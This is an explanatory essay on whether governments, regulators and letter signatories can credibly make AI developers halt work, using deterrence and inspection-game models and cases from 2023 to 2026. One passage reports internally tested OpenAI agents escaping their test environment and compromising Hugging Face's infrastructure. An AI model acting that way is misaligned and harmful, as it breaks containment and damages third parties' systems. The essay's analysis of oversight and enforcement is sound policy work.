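# Can outside calls to halt AI be credible when operators do not comply?

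## What is a call to halt AI, and what would make it credible?

A call to halt AI is a demand from outside that those who train, host, run or use an AI system stop. On 12 June 2026, the American developer Anthropic withdrew two of its most capable models from all customers within hours of a US government order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The privacy group noyb says that Clearview AI, a US company that sells facial recognition to police forces, has ignored bans and fines from several European data protection authorities for years.

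The issuer is the outside party that demands the halt, such as a government, a regulator, a court, a standards body, a coalition of states or a group of people who sign a letter. The operator is whoever would have to stop, usually the company that trained the model but sometimes a cloud provider that hosts it or a business that uses it. An appeal is a call to halt without legal force, such as an open letter. A halt order is a call made under a claimed legal power. It counts as a halt order even if a court later finds that the power did not exist, because the operator usually has to decide whether to comply before any court rules. The legal scholar Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the US government never published the June directive or stated its legal basis. Officials had also made an appeal that day, spending hours trying without success to get Anthropic to pull the model, according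 to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

A company's voluntary halt falls outside the definition, even if many people had been asking for it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and presented this as the company's own choice, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

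Calls to halt AI vary in scope. The June order concerned two models. At the other extreme, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a global "Halt", a moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time). States would enforce it together, possibly for decades. The paper uses a separate term, "Off Switch", for the technical, legal and institutional means of carrying out a Halt. The distinction is useful because governments could agree on a Halt long before anyone had built the Off Switch.

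Other calls do not specify what should stop. When the heads of several AI companies endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, the analyst Ed Zitron objected in an article on MyJoyOnline that nobody had explained in substance what a slowdown was. An operator can describe almost any conduct as compliance with a demand that vague, so nobody can show that the operator has breached it.

### Four activities that can stop separately

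Training produces a model. It begins with pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Post-training then shapes the model for particular uses through further, usually smaller rounds of training. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Public release first gives people outside the company access to the model. The fourth activity is continuing to run an existing service, which customers may have built into their own products.

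Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, classify halts by the activity an authority would have to restrict: training, post-training, or inference (running a trained model). Internal deployment, release and a live service all involve inference, but differ in who uses the model. They point out that the right target depends on how far development has gone. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, limits on training matter less, and the authority has to restrict the machines that run it.

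Outsiders can monitor public releases and running services fairly well, since anyone with an account can check whether a company offers a model and whether it still works. But Perez recounts that Anthropic released its June model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the public behind filters, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. An ordinary customer could have checked only Fable 5. A company may also keep running a model for its own staff after customers lose access.

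Training is much harder to observe. A large run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, both of which leave traces, but the traces do not show what the chips are computing. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged, in the notes to his essay, that smaller internal research continued during Anthropic's delay. An outsider would have needed access to the company's machines, records or staff to confirm that the large run had stopped and that the remaining research was as small as he described.

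Internal deployment is probably the least visible of all. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, a state office can read developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public cannot, because the assessments are exempt from the state's public-records act. Sometimes outsiders encounter the effects of internal deployment before they know the source. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, by Perez's account.

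Much of the activity that recent proposals target happens inside companies, where outsiders see least. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that include independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. A state could not enforce either measure by monitoring only product launches.

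### Compute, model weights and open weights

A trained model is a file of learned numbers called weights. Training starts with more or less arbitrary numbers. The developer's computers then work through the data, adjusting the numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs improve. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which researchers measure in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Compute is the hardware and processing used for this arithmetic.

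The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined a "computing cluster" as a set of machines, joined by fast data-centre networking, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. One Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the definition covered clusters equivalent to about 100,000 or more H100s. At full speed, a cluster at the threshold would perform 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) in about twelve days, though real clusters do not sustain full speed.

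A company cannot easily hide 100,000 such chips. Barnett and colleagues treat compute as the main point of intervention because an authority can track chips, limit who gets them, monitor their use or shut them off, and because production depends on a few dozen highly advanced factories.

A model's weights are a file, so people can copy them, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training the model did. SB 1047 therefore listed theft, inadvertent release and escape of weights among the incidents it was meant to cover.

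Some developers release open weights, which anyone can download. An issuer can order the developer to take the file down, but copies already downloaded will keep working. There may be thousands of operators by then, most of them unknown to the issuer. Barnett and colleagues expect that preventing use at that stage would be very hard. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the November report behind California's recommendations acknowledges a similar difficulty with models already on independent outside servers.

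### Who can call for a halt

Issuers differ mainly in what they can do after the operator says no.

| Issuer | If the operator refuses, it can | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of a letter | Publicise the refusal, lobby for a law, withhold their own labour, custom or money | No legal power |
| Standards body | Refuse or withdraw certification | Matters only where a law, buyer or insurer requires the certificate |
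| Regulator | Fine, ban or order a suspension, where statute allows | Often needs courts, or foreign authorities, to enforce |
| Court | Issue an injunction and punish disobedience with fines, seizure of assets or jail | Needs a case before it, and people or assets within reach |
| National government | Revoke licences, apply export controls, prosecute, order suppliers to cut the operator off | Territory, its own law, its own interest in AI |
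| Coalition of states | Impose sanctions, deny chips, in the extreme use sabotage or force | Members may not act together |

Issuers of a call to halt AI can use one another's authority or work. Signatories may persuade a legislature, a regulator may go to court, and a government may write a private standard into law. Governments can also use supplier control, which means stopping an operator by cutting off something others provide, such as chips, cloud service or power. This matters most when a government can reach the suppliers but not the operator.

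### Three conditions of credibility

A demand is credible when the operator has good reason to believe that the issuer will detect a refusal and impose a penalty that outweighs the gain from continuing. For most issuers, this requires the authority to make the demand, the means to detect a breach, and a penalty they will carry out.

For a call to halt AI to be credible, someone must have the authority to order the halt, and that authority must cover the operator in question. California's November 2026 report recommends that officials be able to halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of loss of human control, with the order in force while courts review it. The state has no such power today, and the legislature would have to approve it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Binding requirements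 to stop are also uncommon more broadly. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments across the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found such requirements in only seven. Where authority does exist, an operator may dispute that it applies. British data protection law covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in Britain, but Clearview says its technology does no such monitoring, as Burt reported in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026).

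Legal authority is also the condition with the clearest exception. A state that can deny another state chips or sabotage its data centres may make a credible demand with little legal authority. Regulators and courts do need it, because without it an operator can get their fines and injunctions annulled and so has little to fear from them.

The second condition is verification, which means outsiders can check that a halt is being observed without relying on the operator's word. The MyJoyOnline article asks who would police a slowdown, and whether everyone would depend on the companies to disclose what they were choosing not to do. How much outsiders must rely on disclosure depends on the activity. A regulator that orders a chatbot offline can find out within minutes whether customers still have access, but one that orders a company to stop using a model internally may have to wait for a whistleblower.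 A company that expects nobody to talk has much less reason to comply.

Finally, the consequence has to be large enough and likely enough to deter the operator. By noyb's count, European authorities have fined Clearview roughly €100 million, but an uncollected fine costs the company very little. An issuer that is able to enforce a halt may still be unwilling to, because the halt can hurt the issuer too. Anthropic described its withdrawn model as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", and a government that takes away such a service will hear complaints from its own citizens and businesses. The government may also want its companies to keep developing AI. "Whoever wins AI, wins", President Trump said in September 2026, in remarks quoted by MyJoyOnline. An American developer who heard that could reasonably doubt that his administration would maintain a broad halt on domestic training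 for long.

All of this assumes that the operator can stop. Perez tested that assumption on about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Two language models from different laboratories coded the cases independently, under a protocol fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. That share probably overstates the problem, because a system switched off in time seldom becomes a reported harm. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked someone with the legal or institutional authority to intervene. Cases involving physical harm or agentic systems, meaning AI that carries out tasks with little human involvement, mostly lacked the technical capacity. A larger penalty would not by itself have stopped a system that nobody had a working means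 of stopping, though the threat of one might have led the operator to build the means beforehand.

### Credible, justified and successful demands

A demand to halt AI can be credible without being justified. It is justified if the danger warrants the halt, and an operator can obey while completely disagreeing that it does, as Anthropic did in June. Perez's framework treats the two questions separately, using "interruption authority" for who may stop what and "epistemic triggers" for what evidence is enough. Demands that are justified but not credible are also common. The signatories of a letter may be right about the danger but have no way to impose consequences if the operator refuses.

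Compliance doesn't prove that a call was credible either. An operator may stop because it agrees with the issuer, fears for its reputation, or was going to stop anyway, so it is hard to infer from a record of compliance how much force the demands had. Later in June 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request, complying under protest, although Perez finds only voluntary agreements behind the request. Formally, this was a successful appeal. But OpenAI had just seen the government take two of a competitor's models off the market, and a person familiar with that episode had predicted its effect to Axios: "Companies will not screw with the White House." The same appeal probably carries more weight from an issuer that can follow it with an order than in an open letter, and OpenAI's compliance alone doesn't show how much that prospect influenced its decision.

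## When does an operator have reason to obey?

An operator that receives a call to halt can weigh what it would earn by carrying on against what the issuer might do about it. Let G be the gain from carrying on for the length of the halt, F the penalty, and p the probability that the issuer catches the breach early enough to deprive the operator of the gain. An operator that obeys gains nothing and pays nothing. One that carries on keeps G with probability 1 − p and pays F with probability p. If it cares only about the average outcome, it violates the halt when

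(1 − p)G > pF

or, rearranged, when p is below G/(G + F).

Suppose, for illustration, that a model earns $1 billion a month and a regulator orders it offline for six months, so G is $6 billion. The regulator can fine the company 3% of its annual turnover, the ceiling for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. If turnover is $65 billion, F is $1.95 billion. The company then has reason to obey only if it thinks the chance of timely detection is above G/(G + F), or 6/7.95, which is about 75%.

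Whether the fine deters the company depends heavily on how soon the regulator detects noncompliance. If the regulator imposes the fine only after the six months are over, the company has already made its $6 billion, and its expected payoff is G − pF. Even if detection is certain, the company comes out $4.05 billion ahead, so no value of p deters it. The fine would have to exceed $6 billion, or about 9% of turnover, if detection were certain, and $12 billion if the company had an even chance of escaping detection. If the regulator is certain to catch the company but needs some months to do it, the company keeps $1 billion for each month that passes and then pays $1.95 billion, so it comes out ahead if the regulator takes longer than about two months.

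The figures for a real company would be harder to estimate. Revenue overstates the gain from defying a halt, because a company that switches off a model also saves the cost of running it. But revenue leaves out the customers who would move to a competitor during the halt and not return, and a developer that fears losing its lead may value six more months of operation at far more than six months' sales. The penalty can also be larger than the fine if it includes lost government contracts, resignations or the prosecution of executives.

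This reasoning comes from the economics of crime. According to Spengler, of the University of York, Gary Becker argued in 1968 that whether people offend depends on both the probability of detection and the size of the penalty, and that the most efficient deterrent combines the largest possible penalty with the least detection effort. By that logic, a regulator could spend less on inspectors if it raised the fine. In the example, a 10% chance of detection would be enough if the fine were nine times the gain, or $54 billion. That is more than four-fifths of the company's annual turnover, and few legislatures would authorise it. And if a $20 billion fine would bankrupt a company, the other $34 billion would not deter it further.

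### Would the issuer carry out the threat?

Somebody has to impose the penalty, which often harms them too, and the operator will ask whether they would really do it. Game theorists answer this by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first.

Suppose a government threatens to make cloud providers cut a company off unless it withdraws a model. If the company refuses, the government must either carry out the threat or back down. Suppose the cut-off would at that point cost the government the equivalent of $5 billion in disrupted businesses, broken public services and ground lost to foreign rivals, and the reduction in danger would be worth $3 billion to it. The government would back down. The company can foresee this, so it refuses, even if the cut-off would ruin it.

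Thomas Schelling made this problem central to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A party that threatens to do something it would rather not do when the time comes needs a way to make the threat believable. Reinhard Selten later formalized the idea as "subgame-perfect equilibrium", which admits only threats that their maker would want to carry out after a refusal. Without that requirement, the company's obedience could count as an equilibrium even if the government would not carry out its threat, because an obedient company never makes the government decide whether to do so.

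The government's reasons for carrying out a penalty depend on the kind of penalty. If a cut-off itself stops the dangerous activity, it still averts harm after the operator has refused, so the government has a reason to go ahead. A fine averts nothing once the harm is done, though it brings in money and costs little to impose. Operators will therefore probably find a fine more credible than a cut-off, but the fine may be too small to make them comply.

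Reputation can make an otherwise empty threat credible. If other developers are watching, the government may expect that backing down would encourage further refusals, costing it another $3 billion. Carrying out the threat would then be worth $6 billion to the government and cost it $5 billion. There is evidence that firms do watch how regulators treat others. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that American paper mills committed fewer water pollution violations after the Environmental Protection Agency fined other mills nearby.

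Selten himself pointed out a difficulty, known as the chain-store paradox. If everyone knows how many confrontations there will be, the issuer has no reputation to protect in the last one and will back down. That makes punishment pointless in the one before, and so on back to the first. Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1982 that a little doubt can restore deterrence for most of the sequence. If operators think there is even a small chance that the issuer will always punish, a more calculating issuer has reason to act as if it will. Conditions for building a reputation are fairly unfavourable in the case of AI halts, because there are few frontier developers and an elected government may not expect to be in office for the next dispute. But OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 is consistent with deterrence through reputation.

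The issuer can also commit itself in advance, so that backing down would be impossible or very damaging to it. A legislature could require suspension after a proven breach and leave the regulator no discretion. It could give the decision to an independent agency whose leaders the operator's customers cannot vote out. Or it could require operators to hold short licences that lapse unless the government renews them, so that the government could punish a defiant operator by doing nothing.

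The issuer of a halt order gives up some flexibility by committing to a penalty in advance. In *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, Leshem and Tabbach compare an enforcer who commits first with one who waits for the offender to act and then fits the level of enforcement to the breach. They look at cases where enforcement can still remedy the harm, which makes waiting attractive. An AI operator may be able to remove that option. If it responds to a halt order by publishing the model's weights, cutting it off later can't recall the copies, and the government has much less reason to do so. A penalty that the government had already bound itself to impose could still have deterred the release.

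### The inspection game

The inequality treats the probability of detection as fixed. But inspection costs money, and an issuer that expects obedience will be tempted to skip inspections. The inspection game is the standard model of this problem. In the simple version below, an inspection costs the issuer c and always reveals a breach in time to avert a harm H, where H is larger than c.

| | Operator halts | Operator carries on |
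|---|---|---|
| Issuer inspects | Issuer −c, operator 0 | Issuer −c, operator −F |
| Issuer does not inspect | Issuer 0, operator 0 | Issuer −H, operator G |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the issuer always inspects, the operator halts, but if the operator always halts, the issuer stops paying for inspections. The operator then carries on, and the issuer starts inspecting again. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

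The operator is indifferent when (1 − p)G = pF, so the issuer inspects at the rate G/(G + F). This is the threshold from the compliance inequality, about 75% in the example. If the operator violates at the rate q, the issuer expects to lose qH if it does not inspect and c if it does. The issuer is indifferent when qH = c, so the operator violates at the rate c/H. If an inspection costs $20 million and averts $1 billion in harm, again invented figures, the operator violates 2% of the time.

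The violation rate in equilibrium does not depend on the size of the penalty. The political scientist George Tsebelis proves this for a general game between police and public in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), and shows that a larger penalty instead lowers the frequency of enforcement. Doubling the fine in the example would cut the inspection rate from 75% to about 61% and leave violations at 2%. People offend less at first when the penalty rises, but the police then patrol less, and offending returns to its earlier rate.

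Tsebelis calls the usual reasoning the Robinson Crusoe fallacy because it treats a rational opponent as part of nature. Police respond to how many drivers speed, whereas the chance of rain doesn't depend on how many people carry umbrellas. He shows that rewards for good behaviour fail in the same way, so on this model a government that compensated developers for halting would end up with fewer inspections and the same number of violations. Tsebelis argues that the players needn't be unusually clever, since they would reach the same equilibrium by comparing how well each option had worked and switching to the better one.

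An issuer that wants fewer violations therefore has to change its own incentives, either by making inspections cheaper or by caring more about the harm. If better monitoring cut the cost of an inspection from $20 million to $5 million, violations would fall from 2% to 0.5%. A government that privately doubts the danger has a small H, so its operators will violate more often, whatever fines the law sets.

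In some versions of the game, an offender keeps the gain even when caught. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes one in which the equilibrium inspection rate is the gain divided by the penalty. With the example's figures, that ratio is about three. An inspection rate cannot exceed one, so the operator carries on, as it did when the fine came too late. A larger fine could change that by bringing the ratio below one. Tsebelis's result applies only once the penalty is large enough for inspections to deter at all.

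Other scholars have disputed the result on broader grounds. Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debated whether a single encounter between two players was the right model. Bianco wanted a repeated game and Ordeshook wanted more than two players, while Tsebelis defended his analysis. In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) split the payoffs into finer parts, rebuilt the game using findings from empirical studies, and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all.

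The equilibrium also may not describe a halt on AI well. A violation rate of 2% makes sense for millions of drivers, but for three or four developers under one order, it has to mean something like the probability that a given developer cheats. Those developers would also have few chances to learn the inspector's habits. Public inspectors often can't adjust freely either, because the law sets their budgets and duties for a year or more.

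### Committing to an inspection rate

An inspector may do better by announcing a strategy and committing to it before the other side chooses. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys models of this kind, in which the inspector is called the "leader". *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general proof that the leader commits to the same inspection rate as in the ordinary equilibrium, and that the other side then obeys with certainty.

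Suppose the issuer commits to inspecting 76% of the time. An operator that carries on then expects 24% of $6 billion minus 76% of $1.95 billion, a loss of about $42 million. It does better by halting, and the issuer's commitment means inspections will continue even if everyone complies. Violations fall from 2% to zero. The issuer's expected cost per round also falls, from c, or $20 million, which includes inspections and undetected breaches, to about $15 million for inspections alone.

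Commitment also makes the fine useful again, because a larger F lowers the inspection rate that the issuer must promise while obedience remains complete. This is close to Becker's original advice, except that the operator must be able to verify that inspections happen at the promised rate. When each inspection is due, the issuer would still prefer to skip it, since it expects to find nothing. Von Stengel describes using a "roulette wheel", a randomising device with a verifiable probability, to decide when to inspect. For AI, a statute or treaty could fix the number of inspections and have an outside body draw the dates.

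A fixed number of inspections creates a problem, because the operator knows when the last one has been used. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover. If the inspector commits to a strategy in advance, the operator obeys while any inspections remain, then violates in every period left. In the example, the six-month halt can be divided into months, with a gain of $1 billion for each month of violation and a fine of $1.95 billion for a detected one. By von Stengel's formula, the operator then expects to get away with about 1.9 months of violation if there is one inspection, about 0.7 months if there are two, and about 0.2 if there are three. An inspector free to return at any time could deter the operator with an independent 34% chance of inspection each month, or about two visits on average over the halt, because the operator would never know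 that the last visit had passed.

An inspector who can commit to a policy in advance can do without fines. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, studies a principal who can mandate actions and pay for inspections but cannot use money to punish or reward. If she can commit fully, she inspects some agents at random and rewards those whose reports prove truthful. In a halt, the reward might be permission to resume work earlier.

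### When each firm would stop if the others did

An operator's gain from continuing depends partly on what its competitors do. Developers often say they can't stop alone, which may describe either of two quite different situations.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better by continuing, regardless of what the others do, even though all would be better off if they all stopped. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each firm prefers to stop if the others stop and to continue if they don't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use both games to analyse competition, mainly between states, to build AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. They start with the payoffs that supporters of a race seem to assume, then revise those payoffs.

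| A player's payoff if | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

They make three changes. They lower the payoff when both race, because haste makes catastrophe more likely. They lower the payoff for racing alone, because they doubt the winner could get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. Rivals might steal the model's weights, for instance, or sabotage the project. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint to reflect the benefits of cooperation. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters.

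If the numbers are taken literally, a player in the assurance game should stop when it thinks the other player is more than one-third likely to stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, no probability is high enough. Even in the assurance game, it is hard to be confident enough when there are many competitors. Suppose a firm has four rivals, each independently 80% likely to stop, and a single defector would spoil the halt. The chance that all four stop is 41%, which is enough. Adding a fifth rival lowers it to 32.8%, just under the one-third threshold.

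In an assurance game, verification may be enough, since each firm mainly needs to know that the others have stopped. An outside body with no power to punish could then make a halt hold. In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that the others have stopped only makes cheating more attractive, so the issuer has to change the payoffs. With the payoffs in the table, an expected penalty above 2 would make every player hold back regardless of what the others do. A smaller penalty may be enough when combined with verification, because an expected penalty between 1 and 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement strong enough to restrain the major powers, and they mention severe economic sanctions as a baseline.

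Developers' statements are weak evidence of which game they are playing. When the heads of several companies endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, they may have meant that they would stop if the others did. But a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same thing, because it gains if its rivals believe it and stop. A firm's willingness to accept inspections that would expose its own cheating would be better evidence. The players may also disagree about the game. A government that believes the winner of the race will dominate the rest sees a prisoner's dilemma, and a rival that would prefer mutual restraint can't safely stop while that government thinks so.

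### Unwilling, unable or unsure

The discussion so far assumes that the operator understands the demand, can obey it and chooses whether to. Scholars of international law have debated for decades how often this is true of states. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. When states fail to comply, they argued, it is usually because the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to carry it out, or the change takes time. They considered sanctions costly, rarely used and of little help with any of these causes. They recommended managing compliance through reporting, technical help and ways to settle disputes over a treaty's meaning.

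George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that most states comply with most treaties most of the time, but thought this was largely because the treaties required little that the states wouldn't have done anyway. They argued that "deeper" agreements, which require larger departures from what states would otherwise do, need stronger enforcement because the gain from cheating is greater.

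Both accounts are relevant to halting AI. A company that agrees to delay a release it was going to delay anyway makes a shallow concession. Abandoning its main product for a year under an order would be a much deeper one, with a far larger G in the inequality. A halt on frontier training would also be very deep, so the enforcement account seems to fit it better. But the management account fits the operators in Perez's cases who had no working means of stopping their systems.

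Ambiguity weakens threats even when the issuer is willing to carry them out. If an order is unclear, an operator that honestly tries to comply may still be punished. Let e be the probability of this. Obeying then carries an expected loss of eF, so the operator violates the order when (1 − p)G > (p − e)F. In the example, if e is 20%, the required probability of timely detection rises from 75% to 80%. Schelling argued that threats in general work only if the other side believes it will be spared when it complies. An order that states precisely which models and uses must stop is therefore a stronger deterrent, as well as fairer.

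An issuer often can't tell at first whether an operator is unwilling to comply or confused. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to act under that uncertainty. Their regulator starts with persuasion and escalates only if the firm does not respond, moving through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking the firm's licence. Firms that were merely confused or short of capacity comply during the early steps, when the regulator can help them. Those that face the later steps have shown that they are unwilling. Firms can readily believe that the regulator will take the early steps because these require little effort, and the severe penalties that come later give firms a reason to settle early.

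The scheme suits a long halt with regular inspections better than an emergency. Each step takes time, and in the worked example a company that kept its earnings came out ahead after about two months, even when the regulator was certain to catch it. An issuer that fears imminent harm would have to begin near the top, with suspension, and find out afterwards whether the operator had misunderstood. The issuer also needs a top step that it would be willing to take. If the regulator would never revoke the licence of a company whose model runs in hospitals and government offices, the company can calculate how far up the pyramid it can safely go.

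## What have developers done when asked to stop without legal force?

The signatories of an open letter cannot fine a company or revoke its licence. The penalty for refusing, F in the previous section's inequality, is limited to embarrassment, lost customers or resignations, which a developer with a lot to gain can usually bear. Developers have received several prominent appeals to stop or slow down since 2023, and the leading companies have kept training more capable models. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their work for weeks at a time, but the timing suggests that the appeals had little to do with it.

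### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known appeal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, it called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly.

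The institute explained the scope nine days later in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The pause would not cover other AI research or systems already on the market. The institute answered the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant by saying that a limit could apply to the total computation in a training run. But OpenAI had left GPT-4's figure out of its technical report, so a rival that wanted to comply could not have worked out the limit. The letter also named nobody to verify compliance.

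By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. A few signatories worked for developers, including Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the image-model company Stability AI, and some researchers at Google's DeepMind. The institute's list of prominent names did not include the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, who could have ordered the largest training runs to stop.

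OpenAI came closest to complying with the letter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time". In May he told the US Senate that it had no plans to start within six months, and in June he said it was "nowhere close", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). If that was true, OpenAI followed the letter's main request for all six months. But Altman did not present this as compliance. He complained that an early version of the letter had wrongly claimed GPT-5 was already in training, and that the letter did not address the safety problems of what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. OpenAI continued that work, including plugins that gave the model internet access.

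Outsiders also had little evidence beyond Altman's word. In February, analysts at Morgan Stanley had concluded from Nvidia's sales figures that GPT-5 was already in training. Chip sales could not show whether they were right, and the letter had provided no other way to check.

Google openly kept developing new models. At its developer conference in May, Google (2023) launched PaLM 2, along with more than 25 products that used it, and announced that its next-generation model, Gemini, was "still in training". It claimed that Gemini already showed abilities that no earlier model had. This seems to be the kind of training run the letter was meant to stop, but nobody could show that Google had crossed a threshold because none had been agreed.

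Musk was meanwhile starting his own AI company. A business filing dates X.AI's founding to 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. He announced the company in July with staff recruited from DeepMind and Microsoft, as Pastis (2023) reported in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* A six-month limit at the level of GPT-4 would have barely constrained a newcomer with no model and would have given it time to catch up. Musk may well have been sincere, since he had warned about AI for years, but rivals could not infer from his signature that he would stop once stopping would set back his own company.

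The institute believed that the labs would like to pause but that competition held them back, so a joint public commitment would relieve the pressure on all of them. In the previous section's terms, it thought they were in an assurance game. Even if it was right, each lab still needed a way to know that the others had stopped. In September, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the work was "still charging ahead".

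### Later appeals asked for less, or for something further off

The institute's next major appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025, asked for an open-ended ban on developing AI far more capable than humans, which nobody had yet built. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it, according to a newsletter of the Future of Life Institute. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 initial signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The total later passed 50,000, according to a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American research group.

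The breadth of that list matters to politicians, but the statement is even harder for developers to breach than the 2023 letter, because it sets no date and gives no way to tell when work on an ordinary successor model becomes work on superintelligence.

In 2026 the companies began making requests of their own. Anthropic wrote in June that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must decide on the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

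On 28 July, employees of several developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In a passage that the programmer Willison quoted on his blog, the letter asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. A copy of the signatory list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) shows 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later passed 1,300.

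The open letter from frontier lab employees asked for the ability to brake AI development but, as The Decoder pointed out, did not ask anyone to brake, so it was not a call to halt AI. Its signatories argued that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not exist. They included people with considerable power over training, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A company can safely endorse such a request because it has nothing to comply with until somebody else builds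 the tools.

Amodei went further in his 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", whose three steps he later summarised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access. Second, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

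Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Of these replies, only Altman's committed a company to anything specific, which was access for evaluators. No chief executive named a training run that their company would delay. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

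The evaluators could still matter a great deal, because they might one day confirm that a run had stopped. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but thinks the companies have fallen short of it in practice. He writes that they give evaluators some access, but less than an employee has, partly to protect intellectual property.

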